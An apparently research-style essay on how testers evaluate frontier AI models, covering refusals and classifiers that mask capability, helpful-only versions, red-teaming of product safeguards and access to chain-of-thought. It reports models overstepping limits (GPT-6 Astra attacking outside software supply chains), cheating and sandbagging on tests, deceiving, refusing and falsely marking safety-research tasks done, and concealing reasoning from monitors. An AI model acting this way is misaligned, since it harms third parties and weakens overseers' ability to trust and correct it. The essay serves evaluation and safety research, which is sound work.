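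Harder tests also take longer to run. In late 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's models on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with no planted route for an attack. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A tester can run several copies at once, but cannot correct a fault in the setup until the first results are in. In Zero Energy, for example, an error in the network's router let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Correcting an error like that and rerunning everything could use up most of a three-day test period.

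Testers cannot build a network like Zero Energy after the model arrives. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the network, and that OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's director said he had expected the tests to last much longer. If a model solves every available task, the tester learns that the model is at least that capable but has nothing harder to give it before launch.

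### Earlier access or a more final model

Giving testers more time usually means starting earlier, on a less finished model. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, and the American framework allows up to 30 days. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Longer access also takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the launch.

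Capability tests need the most time and are least affected by starting on an early version. If an early version can do a task, later ones probably can too, and testers can reuse their prompts and agent software on the next checkpoint. Tests of propensity and safeguards depend more on the final version. Testers would lose less by starting capability tests early and keeping the last days for the other two than by running all the tests early or all of them late.

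To check whether the tested version matches the released one, a tester needs more than one checkpoint. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, according to Ticong. In November 2026 OpenAI went further, but with four private assessors rather than government testers. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised the assessors "deep access" that can include checkpoints, source code and training data. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards).

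Testers could also repeat a selection of their tests on the final version, with the same settings. A few automated tests would catch a large change, but detecting a moderate one takes many runs, as the Mythos Preview figures show. Computing costs are manageable. Using Help Net Security's figures, 45 runs would cost about $7,600 at $168 each, the median for a GPT-6.2 Astra run, or $19,300 at $429 each, GPT-6 Astra's cost per solution. The greater difficulty is that the developer has to stop changing the model a few days before launch.

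A developer can also tell testers what it has changed. Anthropic wrote that it found no significant differences between the Sonnet 4.5 snapshots it had shared and the released model in the areas that it or the outside testers had studied. This statement is useful, but it is the company's own judgement and does not list the changes. In a fuller statement, the developer would say whether the weights, system prompt, tools, reasoning budget or filters had changed since the test, and give both versions' results on the same tasks. Independent testers could check those results if they kept access to the old checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping this access so that others can repeat a test.

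Testing after release removes most of the time pressure and gives the tester the version that customers use, but any danger the tester finds is already on the market. AI Security Institute staff see it as an addition to earlier tests. They propose repeating tests when a developer updates the model significantly, gives it new tools or a longer context window (the amount of text it can handle at once), or lets customers fine-tune it. They would also retest after advances elsewhere, such as new agent software or a new way round safeguards, because these can let users get more out of a model even if its developer hasn't changed it.

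## What changes when refusals and filters are removed?

Even a tester with the final version and plenty of time may learn little about what the network can do, because refusals and filters hide much of its ability. A short formula shows how much they can hide.

### A simple model of a test score

Take one kind of harmful task. Let r be the share of attempts that the model refuses, and b the share of its remaining answers that a classifier blocks. Let c be the success rate when the model does try. A tester of the production version then sees

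observed success = c(1 − r)(1 − b).

Suppose that c = 0.40, r = 0.90 and b = 0.50. The model answers one request in ten, half of those answers get past the classifier, and 40 per cent of those are correct. Observed success is 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.02, or 2 per cent. A model that never refuses, has no filter and is bad at the task could get the same score. A tester cannot distinguish the two models by score alone. The difference matters because a thief who stole the first model and trained away its refusals would have a tool that works 40 per cent of the time.

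A 2 per cent success rate also gives little protection against a user who keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, a user who makes a hundred has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100).

With the same numbers, here is what a tester would see with each combination of protections:

| Version tested | Success per attempt | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
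| Production version | 2% | 82% |
| Classifiers off, refusals left in | 4% | 66% |
| Helpful-only version behind the classifiers | 20% | 11% |
| Helpful-only version, classifiers off | 40% | 0.6% |

Ten failures in a row are the most likely outcome with the production version, so they are very weak evidence that the network lacks the skill. With the helpful-only version and no classifiers, a model with a 40 per cent success rate would fail all ten attempts in fewer than one test in a hundred. A tester who saw ten failures with this version could fairly conclude that the success rate is well below 40 per cent.

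The 87 per cent figure assumes that attempts are independent, but a model tends to refuse the same request every time. Suppose it always refuses 90 per cent of requests and always attempts the rest. The average success rate is still 2 per cent, but someone who picks one request at random and repeats it a hundred times has only about a 10 per cent chance of success, because there is a 90 per cent chance that they picked a request the model always refuses. Real attackers reword the request after each refusal, which lowers r and b, so their chances could be better than 87 per cent.

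The numbers can also be linked within a single attempt, because a good classifier blocks correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it blocked 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, it would still block half of all answers in the example, but the success rate would be 0.8 per cent instead of 2. Calculating the success rate from the average blocking rate and average skill would then make the product look more dangerous than it is.

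The formula leaves out account bans. In the example, the classifier blocks 5 per cent of all attempts and 2 per cent succeed. If the company closed the account at the first block, a user would have a two-in-seven chance (29 per cent) of succeeding before the ban, however many attempts they had planned. A second account would raise the chance to 49 per cent.

Filters have more chances to stop a model during a long task. AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones", for example, has 32 steps. If a classifier had a 5 per cent chance of blocking each step, a model capable of every step would complete an attack of that length only 19 per cent of the time. This assumes that a single block ends the attack. An agent that can try another route after a block would succeed more often.

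### How developers make a helpful-only version

A developer can make a helpful-only version in two ways. It can go back to a checkpoint from before the refusal training and train that checkpoint to follow instructions, leaving out the examples and rewards that teach a model to decline. The result may lack other things the released model learned later. Or the developer can train the finished model further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, but this can alter the model's existing skills.

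Either way, the refusals are removed from the network itself. Switching off the classifiers only sets b to zero in the formula and leaves r unchanged. The model can still refuse many requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports high refusal rates against a fixed set of jailbreaks in a test run without the product's other safeguards.

AISI has often tested models with the classifiers off. OpenAI writes that the institute disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers in one test "to measure underlying capability". Turning off the classifiers works well when the model itself seldom refuses the task. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that on AISI's simulated network Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. AISI had disabled the safeguards, according to Help Net Security.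 Since every finished run succeeded, refusals did not lower the scores, and a helpful-only version could not have done better.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the same network. Lack of skill is the obvious explanation, but a reader would need the transcripts to rule out refusals. The successful runs do not measure how often a customer could do the same. According to Mathur, AISI pointed out that a real attacker also has to deal with safeguards and monitoring, get into the network, and avoid or outpace its defenders.

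The meaning of "classifiers off" also depends on the product. Anthropic sells Mythos 5 by invitation only and ships it without the classifiers it builds into the generally available Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Testing Mythos 5 without classifiers therefore matches approved users' access in that respect, while testing Fable 5 without them would remove a protection that every customer has.

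### Scores with and without refusals

Testers who have only a version that refuses can try to correct the score afterwards. OpenAI does this for several of its biology tests. It first counts refusals as failures, then calculates a "refusal-adjusted" score that counts every refusal as a success. The adjusted score is an upper bound, because the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong.

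The adjustment can change whether a model crosses a threshold for concern. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent before the adjustment and 90 per cent after it. OpenAI sets the threshold for this test at 80 per cent, the score of the experts' most common answers. On three other tests, the adjustment added between 4 and 15 percentage points but did not move the model across a threshold.

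SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, corrects for refusals differently, by leaving out the refused questions and scoring the rest. On OpenAI's 60-question test, the gap between the two scores is equivalent to 16 refusals, so SecureBio's method would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86 per cent. This estimate is fair only if the refused questions were about as hard as the others. If the model refuses the most dangerous questions and those are also the hardest, the estimate is too high.

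A helpful-only version makes such corrections mostly unnecessary. OpenAI's most serious category of biological risk is helping experts design new threats. For this category, the company reports results on the same tests for the ordinary GPT-6 Astra and a helpful-only version. In most of these tests, the model has to predict the outcome of laboratory experiments.

| Test | Ordinary version | Helpful-only version | OpenAI's threshold |
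|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Which candidate proteins bind to a target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

The helpful-only version did better on two tests and worse on one, and neither version reached a threshold. The differences are small and may be noise. Refusals probably had little effect on these tests, since a request to predict experimental results from a table of data doesn't look harmful. A helpful-only result would have been most useful for the 60-question laboratory test, one of the tests where refusals mattered most, but OpenAI reports only the adjusted score for it.

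Having both versions also helps in interpreting the row of zeros. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 per cent on the same binding test. Refusals are an unlikely cause of its successor's zero, because the helpful-only version also scored zero. The test was also flawed, since some interim checkpoints inferred from a variable's name how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI is retiring the test.

### Where a helpful-only version misleads

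A helpful-only version may still refuse some requests. The model may have learned to refuse from examples in its training text, or the developer may have removed only some of the protections. OpenAI describes the variants it gave AISI in 2025 as having "certain guardrails removed". SecureBio tested a checkpoint of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI calls "bio-railfree". The name suggests that OpenAI removed the refusals for biology and perhaps no others. If so, the same checkpoint would still refuse some requests from a cyber tester.

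Testers can count outright refusals in the transcripts, but partial answers are harder to spot. OpenAI trains its models to give "safe completions", which answer a sensitive question but leave out the dangerous part. An automatic grader may mark such an answer as wrong rather than as a partial refusal. A low score from a supposedly helpful-only model is therefore more convincing if the tester has read a sample of its failures and checked that the model attempted full answers.

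The extra training can also change the model's skills. OpenAI's score on the protein test dropped from 0.40 to 0.35, a possible example, though chance could explain it. To account for such changes, OpenAI reports the better of the two results in its table. This is sensible for judging risk, because an attacker might have access to either version. When tests are noisy, the higher of two scores tends to be slightly too high, but this errs on the side of caution.

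Results about propensities are the least likely to carry over from a model without refusals to one with them. Rewarding a model for obeying harmful requests could make it more willing to deceive someone on request, and could also change how it behaves when nobody has asked it to deceive. A tester studying propensities therefore keeps the refusal training but may still want the classifiers off, since they would stop the behaviour before the tester could see where it led. AISI chose this combination for GPT-6 Astra.

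### GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test of whether the model would attack outsiders while working on a legitimate security exercise. Models had done so in several real incidents in the summer of 2026, including one in AISI's own testing.

The team had a model write 100 scenarios in which the tested model had to break into a machine on a specified network. The instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and most scenarios began with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated all the computers, websites and people that the tested model dealt with. The team ran each scenario five times.

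GPT-6 Astra sometimes tried to reach its target through open-source software that the target appeared to use. It looked up the software's maintainers, wrote malicious code, created false identities and tried to get the code accepted. Nobody had asked for this or suggested it. The model tried to deliver the malicious code in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 ran on fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues include runs in which the simulated maintainer rejected the code, although news reports call these completed attacks.

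The result shows that GPT-6 Astra's own training did not reliably keep it within its instructions in these simulations. It does not measure the effect of the classifiers, because AISI ran all the tests without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. The rates of 29.2 and 6.3 per cent are therefore for two models tested under the same condition. Souly and colleagues think the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Blocking half of the attacks would have reduced the 29.2 per cent rate to about 15 per cent, and blocking nine in ten would have reduced it to about 3 per cent. AISI could measure the actual effect by running the same scenarios again with the classifiers on.

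Even when used only to compare two models, the figures reflect both willingness and skill. Many runs ended because the budget ran out while the model was still stuck on an earlier stage, especially setting up a false identity. A model that was equally willing but worse at getting past sign-up checks would have reached the last stage less often, which could explain some of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for all the models might also have been higher with more time.

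The wording of the instructions had a large effect. The original instructions listed the permitted networks, which did not include the internet, but did not explicitly rule out everything else. After AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", the most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios that had most often triggered it in early tests of GPT-6 Astra. A customer who writes careful instructions would therefore see this behaviour much less often, though 8 per cent is still a high rate for attacks on a stranger's software.

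In the same ten scenarios, the model requested permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, telling it to continue and use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. Developers commonly use such replies for agents that work unattended. A person could have refused permission, so the rate may be lower where someone is supervising the model.

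It is also uncertain how much the simulation itself contributed to the attacks. AISI could read the model's full chain of thought, in which the model often considered whether its surroundings were real and sometimes gave their unreality as a reason to attack. If it attacks only when it believes that nobody can be hurt, the test is a poor guide to how it would behave on real networks. In an earlier round, which OpenAI describes in the system card, AISI recorded the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. The rate rose after AISI made the simulation more realistic, which is mild evidence that the model was not attacking mainly because it saw through the simulation. But AISI also changed other parts of the set-up between the rounds, and it warns that the effect of the model's awareness of being in a simulation is an open question.

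OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. The company took extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier, forbidden target next to the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt on the forbidden target 55.4 per cent of the time at the highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also ran this test without cyber safeguards, so the filters do not explain the disagreement. However, the temptation differed between the tests. GPT-6 Astra left alone a forbidden machine beside its target in OpenAI's test but sometimes went after an outside software project in the other. Both results can be correct, and neither shows that one model is generally better behaved than the other.

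### Taking a product's safeguards apart

Versions with fewer protections are also useful for testing the protections. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described such work with the British and American institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers AISI's attacks on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The attacks began in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The paper also covers CAISI's separate work on ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and operate a computer for its user. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers both institutes' tests of its "constitutional classifiers", the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks.

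| What the testers received | From OpenAI (AISI's biology work) | From Anthropic (AISI and CAISI) | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Unreleased safeguard systems | Several early versions of the classifiers | Finding faults before customers rely on the safeguards |
| Protection settings | Helpful-only variants; individual protections switched off; custom set-ups | Versions from wholly unprotected to fully protected, including helpful-only variants | Attacking one layer at a time |
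| Signals from the filters | Reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | Classifier scores | Seeing how close a blocked attempt came |
| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse; details of the safeguards' design | Design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, internal reports, detailed content rules | Choosing where to attack |
| Account bans | Switched off | Not mentioned | Continuing after many flagged attempts |

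The monitor's reasoning in OpenAI's column comes from a separate model that checks the conversation, not from the chain of thought of the model under test. Reading it can show a tester why the monitor flagged one message but not a similar one. A classifier score is cruder, but testers can compare it across thousands of attempts. If a change of wording lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.60, the tester knows that the change helped even if the filter blocked both messages, while a customer would see only that both were blocked.

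Testers can save a lot of work by attacking each layer separately. Suppose one idea in 20 gets past the model's refusals and, independently, one in 20 gets past the classifier. A tester facing the whole product would need 400 ideas on average to find one that gets past both. A tester who can switch the layers on and off needs about 20 for each, or 40 in all. The two attacks still have to work together, and sometimes they won't, because a disguise that gets past the classifier can also confuse the model. Anthropic describes a similar progression, in which testers first developed attacks against unprotected models and then refined them against increasingly strong defences.

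Testers could also score a jailbroken model's answer by comparing it with a full answer from a helpful-only version of the same model. Anthropic writes that these versions allowed "precise harmful output scoring".

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. Some of the weaknesses were settings that let harmful material into or out of the product without moderation. A tester who examined only the model or only the classifier would have missed these, because the fault was in how the parts were connected. OpenAI says that testing the complete product was especially useful.

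Anthropic's testers found weaknesses both before and after the classifiers went into use, including several universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work for many different harmful requests. Anthropic fixed some weaknesses individually. It redesigned the safeguards in response to one jailbreak, which had exposed a whole class of problems that a single fix would not have removed.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent needed less special access. Early access to the product helped its staff understand the design, but they carried out the later attacks on the released system. They found two previously unknown security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more analysis it built a complete attack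 that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI mostly needed expertise and time for this work, and a shorter project might have ended with CAISI still believing the flaws were useless.

These accounts come from the companies, which had reason to present the work as a success. AISI published only a short statement at the time and referred readers to the companies' posts. Neither company published success rates from before and after the corrections, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the safeguards improved.

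### Attackers without these aids

One objection is that the tests were unrealistic. A criminal can't read the monitor's reasoning or the company's internal policies, and the company may close the criminal's account after a few suspicious messages. A team of specialists working without these obstacles may have found jailbreaks that no outsider would ever find.

OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would not have these resources, and that AISI found some failures that would be much harder for malicious users to discover, but says the resources made the search more efficient. The company wants to know about a weakness whether or not it is easy to find, and a government team has a few months to look for what many attackers could look for indefinitely.

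According to OpenAI, AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger during the collaboration. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak against the complete system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. Anyone who tried to develop such an attack on the real product would probably attract attention and eventually lose their account.

This is a reasonable inference, but the collaboration did not test it. OpenAI had switched off the bans, so AISI could count the flags but not see how quickly the company would have acted on them, or whether it would have recognised the same person behind several accounts. As the earlier example shows, even a second account can make an attacker much more likely to succeed.

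An attacker can also develop a jailbreak elsewhere, such as on an open-weight model or another company's product, and try only the finished version on the real target, which would set off far fewer flags. Jailbreaks sometimes carry over between models, as UK AISI's did in 2024 from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the upgraded one. But those were two versions of the same company's model, and protections were stronger in 2025, so jailbreaks developed elsewhere may carry over less well today.

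The time AISI's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published at the end of 2025. Every system they had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The department does not mention which aids the staff had. An equally skilled outsider would need longer than several hours if the staff could see classifier scores and did not have to worry about bans, but about as long if they worked as ordinary customers.

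An institute could measure how much the extra access helps by having two of its teams test the same product. One team would have the prototypes, scores and documents, while the other would use ordinary accounts and have to open a new one whenever the company banned one. The first team would probably find more weaknesses for the developer to correct. The second team's work would show how long an outsider needs to find weaknesses and how many accounts that takes.

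## What does seeing the model's reasoning add?

Using a helpful-only version with the classifiers off removes most refusals and all blocked answers. The model can still fail because a tool broke, because it stopped too soon, or because it recognised a test and held back. The final answer may look the same in each case, but the model's chain of thought can help a tester tell them apart.

### Raw reasoning, summaries and no reasoning

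Raw reasoning is the text exactly as the model wrote it. A summary is a shorter account of that text, which another model usually writes. Without either, the tester sees only the answer and, for an agent, the commands it ran.

A summary of the model's reasoning gives the general plan but may omit an important detail, such as a remark that the task looks like a test. A tester who finds no such remark in the summary can't tell whether the model never wrote one or the summary left it out. Summaries can also hide odd wording. METR found phrases such as "code illusions" in the raw reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model it tested in November 2025. Reasoning becomes harder to check as it drifts from ordinary language, and a tester who sees only a tidy summary would not notice the drift.

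In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally gave customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the raw text. Testers have often seen more, but not consistently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) reports that AISI had the full reasoning of three Claude models for a study of research sabotage, but none of GPT-5's. METR saw GPT-5's reasoning in some of its assessments, and Apollo Research had rate-limited access to it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In June 2026 METR had the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), but Apollo did not. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI cites the raw chain of thought in its findings, while Apollo could see the reasoning on only two of its three days of testing, according to OpenAI.

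Testers may have to give up some confidentiality to see a model's reasoning. OpenAI gave METR a separate connection to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that showed the model's reasoning but lacked "zero data retention", a guarantee that the developer will not store what the tester sends. A government tester offered the same terms would have to decide whether seeing the reasoning was worth letting the developer keep copies of its test tasks.

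### Ten failures

Suppose a tester asks a model to write ten exploits and it fails every time. If all ten were fair attempts, the tester could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is below 26 per cent. To find out whether the attempts were fair, the tester reads each transcript and checks whether the tools worked and whether the model tried, kept trying, and was trying to solve the task rather than do something else.

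| Runs | What the transcript contains | Why the run failed | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Several sensible attempts, based on a wrong idea of how the target program works | Could not do the task | Counts a failure |
| 2 | A decision that the exploit is too dangerous, then an answer without the key step | Refused | Reruns on a version with fewer refusals |
| 2 | A correct command, then an error from the tool | Tool fault | Repairs the tool and reruns |
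| 1 | A remark that the task will take too long; most of the budget is unspent | Gave up early | Reruns with an instruction to continue |
| 1 | A search for the answer file, whose contents the model submits | Cheated | Closes the loophole and reruns |
| 1 | A remark that this is a test of dangerous skills, then a deliberately weak answer | Judged that it was being tested and held back | Reruns in a more realistic setting |

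Only three runs were fair attempts. The observed success rate is still zero, but three failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 63 per cent. If three of the seven reruns then succeed, the model has solved three tasks out of ten, and the estimate rises to 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 7 to 65 per cent.

The model wrote in one run that it was underperforming on purpose, so its other failures may also have been deliberate, even if it didn't write that down. But a remark about being tested does not by itself invalidate a run. Souly and colleagues found that models often mentioned the possibility of a test and then did the task anyway.

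A tester can do some of this sorting without seeing any reasoning, because tool faults, open refusals and most cheating appear in the commands and replies. Reasoning is most useful for identifying partial answers, early stopping and deliberate underperformance, which can otherwise look like genuine failures.

### How far the estimates can move

METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max include examples of this sorting. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 50 minutes to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

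METR's staff also read failed runs from an earlier checkpoint and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or needed tools the model did not have. Excluding those tasks raised the estimate to nearly 3 hours 30 minutes. Also counting the cheating as success would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice METR's main figure. METR warns that examining only failures is "a highly biased procedure", because it can correct unfair failures but never unfair successes.

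Little of this depended on visible reasoning. METR examined 81 transcripts that included reasoning, and at most 31 of those could have been among the 385 runs, so METR must have judged most of the runs by the model's actions.

The range was far wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when the cheating runs were left out, and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. METR had the model's raw reasoning, but could not use it to settle which figure was right, because a transcript can reveal that a model cheated without showing whether it could have solved the task honestly.

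AISI has seen similar behaviour in its own tests, where models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target or probed the test software for the answer. AISI thinks the way developers train a model strongly influences how it cheats, so two equally capable models may need quite different corrections to their scores.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 is a useful comparison, although METR is not a government body, because OpenAI's system card describes both METR's access and its reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or survive and copy itself outside human control. It expected these conclusions to hold for a somewhat more capable successor.

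The conclusions rested partly on scores. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, in line with the existing trend. METR was also confident that the model lacked the ability to do at least seven of the tasks, which it never completed.

But low scores are reassuring only if the model was trying. METR had another model, based on OpenAI's o4-mini, review 789 runs for signs of sandbagging, and it found no clear evidence. METR's staff also read some of the reasoning themselves and found that GPT-5 sometimes considered that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it identified the exact METR task it was working on.

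The reasoning, in turn, is good evidence only if training has not taught the model to hide things. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing about them while continuing to act on them. A tester cannot easily detect this from transcripts, so METR asked OpenAI. The company gave several assurances:

- It had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.
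- It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- It knew of no elicitation methods or internal tools that would drastically improve the results.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.

According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), these answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. METR thought that a sufficiently capable model could intentionally undermine its tests, and that GPT-5 could have done so undetected only after an unlikely jump in ability or a drop in how faithful its reasoning was. OpenAI's information helped persuade METR that neither had happened. If the assurance about training pressure had been false, 789 clean transcripts would have been much weaker evidence.

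METR could not check the answers itself. It used a similar list of assurances in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and wrote that it had assumed they were true without verifying them independently. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve that report. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A government tester with the same access would depend on the same unverified answers.

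Reasoning can also help testers distinguish deception from innocent mistakes. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4 per cent of runs, and in those runs its reasoning was deceptive before it acted. GPT-5 was also less likely to mention being tested in the runs where it deceived. This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence that the model behaved better when it thought someone was checking. The helpful-only version was deceptive in 28 per cent of runs, which shows that propensities can change a lot when a developer removes refusals.

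### AISI's study of research sabotage

In its 2026 study, AISI examined whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly sabotage safety research. It tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which it calls Opus 4.5 Preview.

The team used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model simulates the surroundings of another. Sonnet 4.5 wrote the users' messages and the software tools' outputs. It could also rewind a conversation and try a different approach if the tested model refused or suspected a test. To make the setting more realistic, the team copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

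Each scenario combined a research goal, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, with a task, such as writing training examples. The team also varied whether the research was on the tested model or another one, and whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

The team found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a small share of runs, but staff read a sample of these and judged every run in it a false alarm. Most often the model had given reasonable grounds for a less effective choice. The team could not completely rule out that some of these choices were sabotage.

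Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview refused often, especially when the goal was safety research. They sometimes objected that a model's wish to preserve itself could be valid, or that a model should not help train itself. Opus 4.5 Preview refused slightly less with reasoning switched on. Its transcripts suggest this was because it sometimes considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking the matter and did the work.

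When these two models worked alone, they often marked a task as finished without attempting it. The team classed this behaviour as refusal, though a tester who saw only the missing work might have suspected inability or sabotage. After two or three automatic reminders, the models sometimes reconsidered and did the task. Sonnet 4.5 also declined to help AISI's staff format the scenario descriptions for the study.

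### Evaluation awareness and the study's limits

Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5 per cent of cases with reasoning switched off and 36.3 per cent with it on. The figures for Opus 4.5 Preview were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. For GPT-5 the rate was zero, but AISI could not see its reasoning, and GPT-5 wrote little other text while using tools. METR and Apollo had both found GPT-5 reasoning about tests when they could read its chain of thought. AISI's zero therefore results from its limited access, and is almost no evidence about whether GPT-5 suspected a test.

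The team also showed the Claude models pairs of transcripts, one from AISI staff's ordinary use of Claude Code and one from a test, and asked them directly which was the test. When the test simulated similar everyday work, the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The models did better when the test was a sabotage scenario, and often said they chose it because the situation was unusually sensitive. More realistic tools cannot fix this, because an opportunity to sabotage safety research is unusual however well a tester simulates it.

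Souly and colleagues say they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping detection, or only after a trigger they did not try. They tested a limited set of scenarios and did not test other routes to harm, such as poisoning training data. Full access to the Claude models' reasoning makes their result more informative than a count of outputs would be, but the result is still only some evidence against a tendency to sabotage.

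Raw reasoning was also important in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks. In an early subset of runs, chosen because they were likely to trigger the behaviour, the model's reasoning addressed the limits of its task every time, yet the model still often exceeded them, so it probably hadn't just overlooked them. In some runs, its reasoning noted that the replies to its permission requests were automatic, and it went ahead anyway.

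The model's remarks that its surroundings might be simulated do not show whether it would attack real systems. A model may mistake a real system for a simulated one and damage it. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

### How far to trust the text

Reasoning text can omit the considerations that led to an answer, or give a plausible reason that was not the real one. How often this happens seems to depend on how much the model needs to write out its reasoning to reach the answer. In 2025 METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough evidence for an automatic monitor to detect that use. Simple clues that required no written working could leave less evidence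 in the text.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered further reassurance in March 2026. OpenAI gave 13 models problems and told them how to reason, such as by using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time, and often noted in their reasoning that they were failing. A model that cannot control the style of its reasoning probably cannot disguise the content well either. OpenAI called the exercise a proxy, because following an instruction about style is different from a model hiding its own goal. It also did not know whether the result would last.

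This had changed by September, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. These figures cover only question-and-answer tasks and one range of reasoning lengths, so they are not strictly comparable with the March range, but the jump between models is large. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to think about anything except the question, its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and contained nothing about how it found the answer, yet it answered correctly.

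OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI measured this by having a second model read the reasoning and answer questions about what GPT-6 Astra had done. Most of the difference came from GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. The difference shrank when both models reasoned at greater length, but it remained in one set of health questions. When OpenAI changed the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning gave a seemingly unrelated justification. The model could sometimes avoid detection by OpenAI's monitors when told to, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

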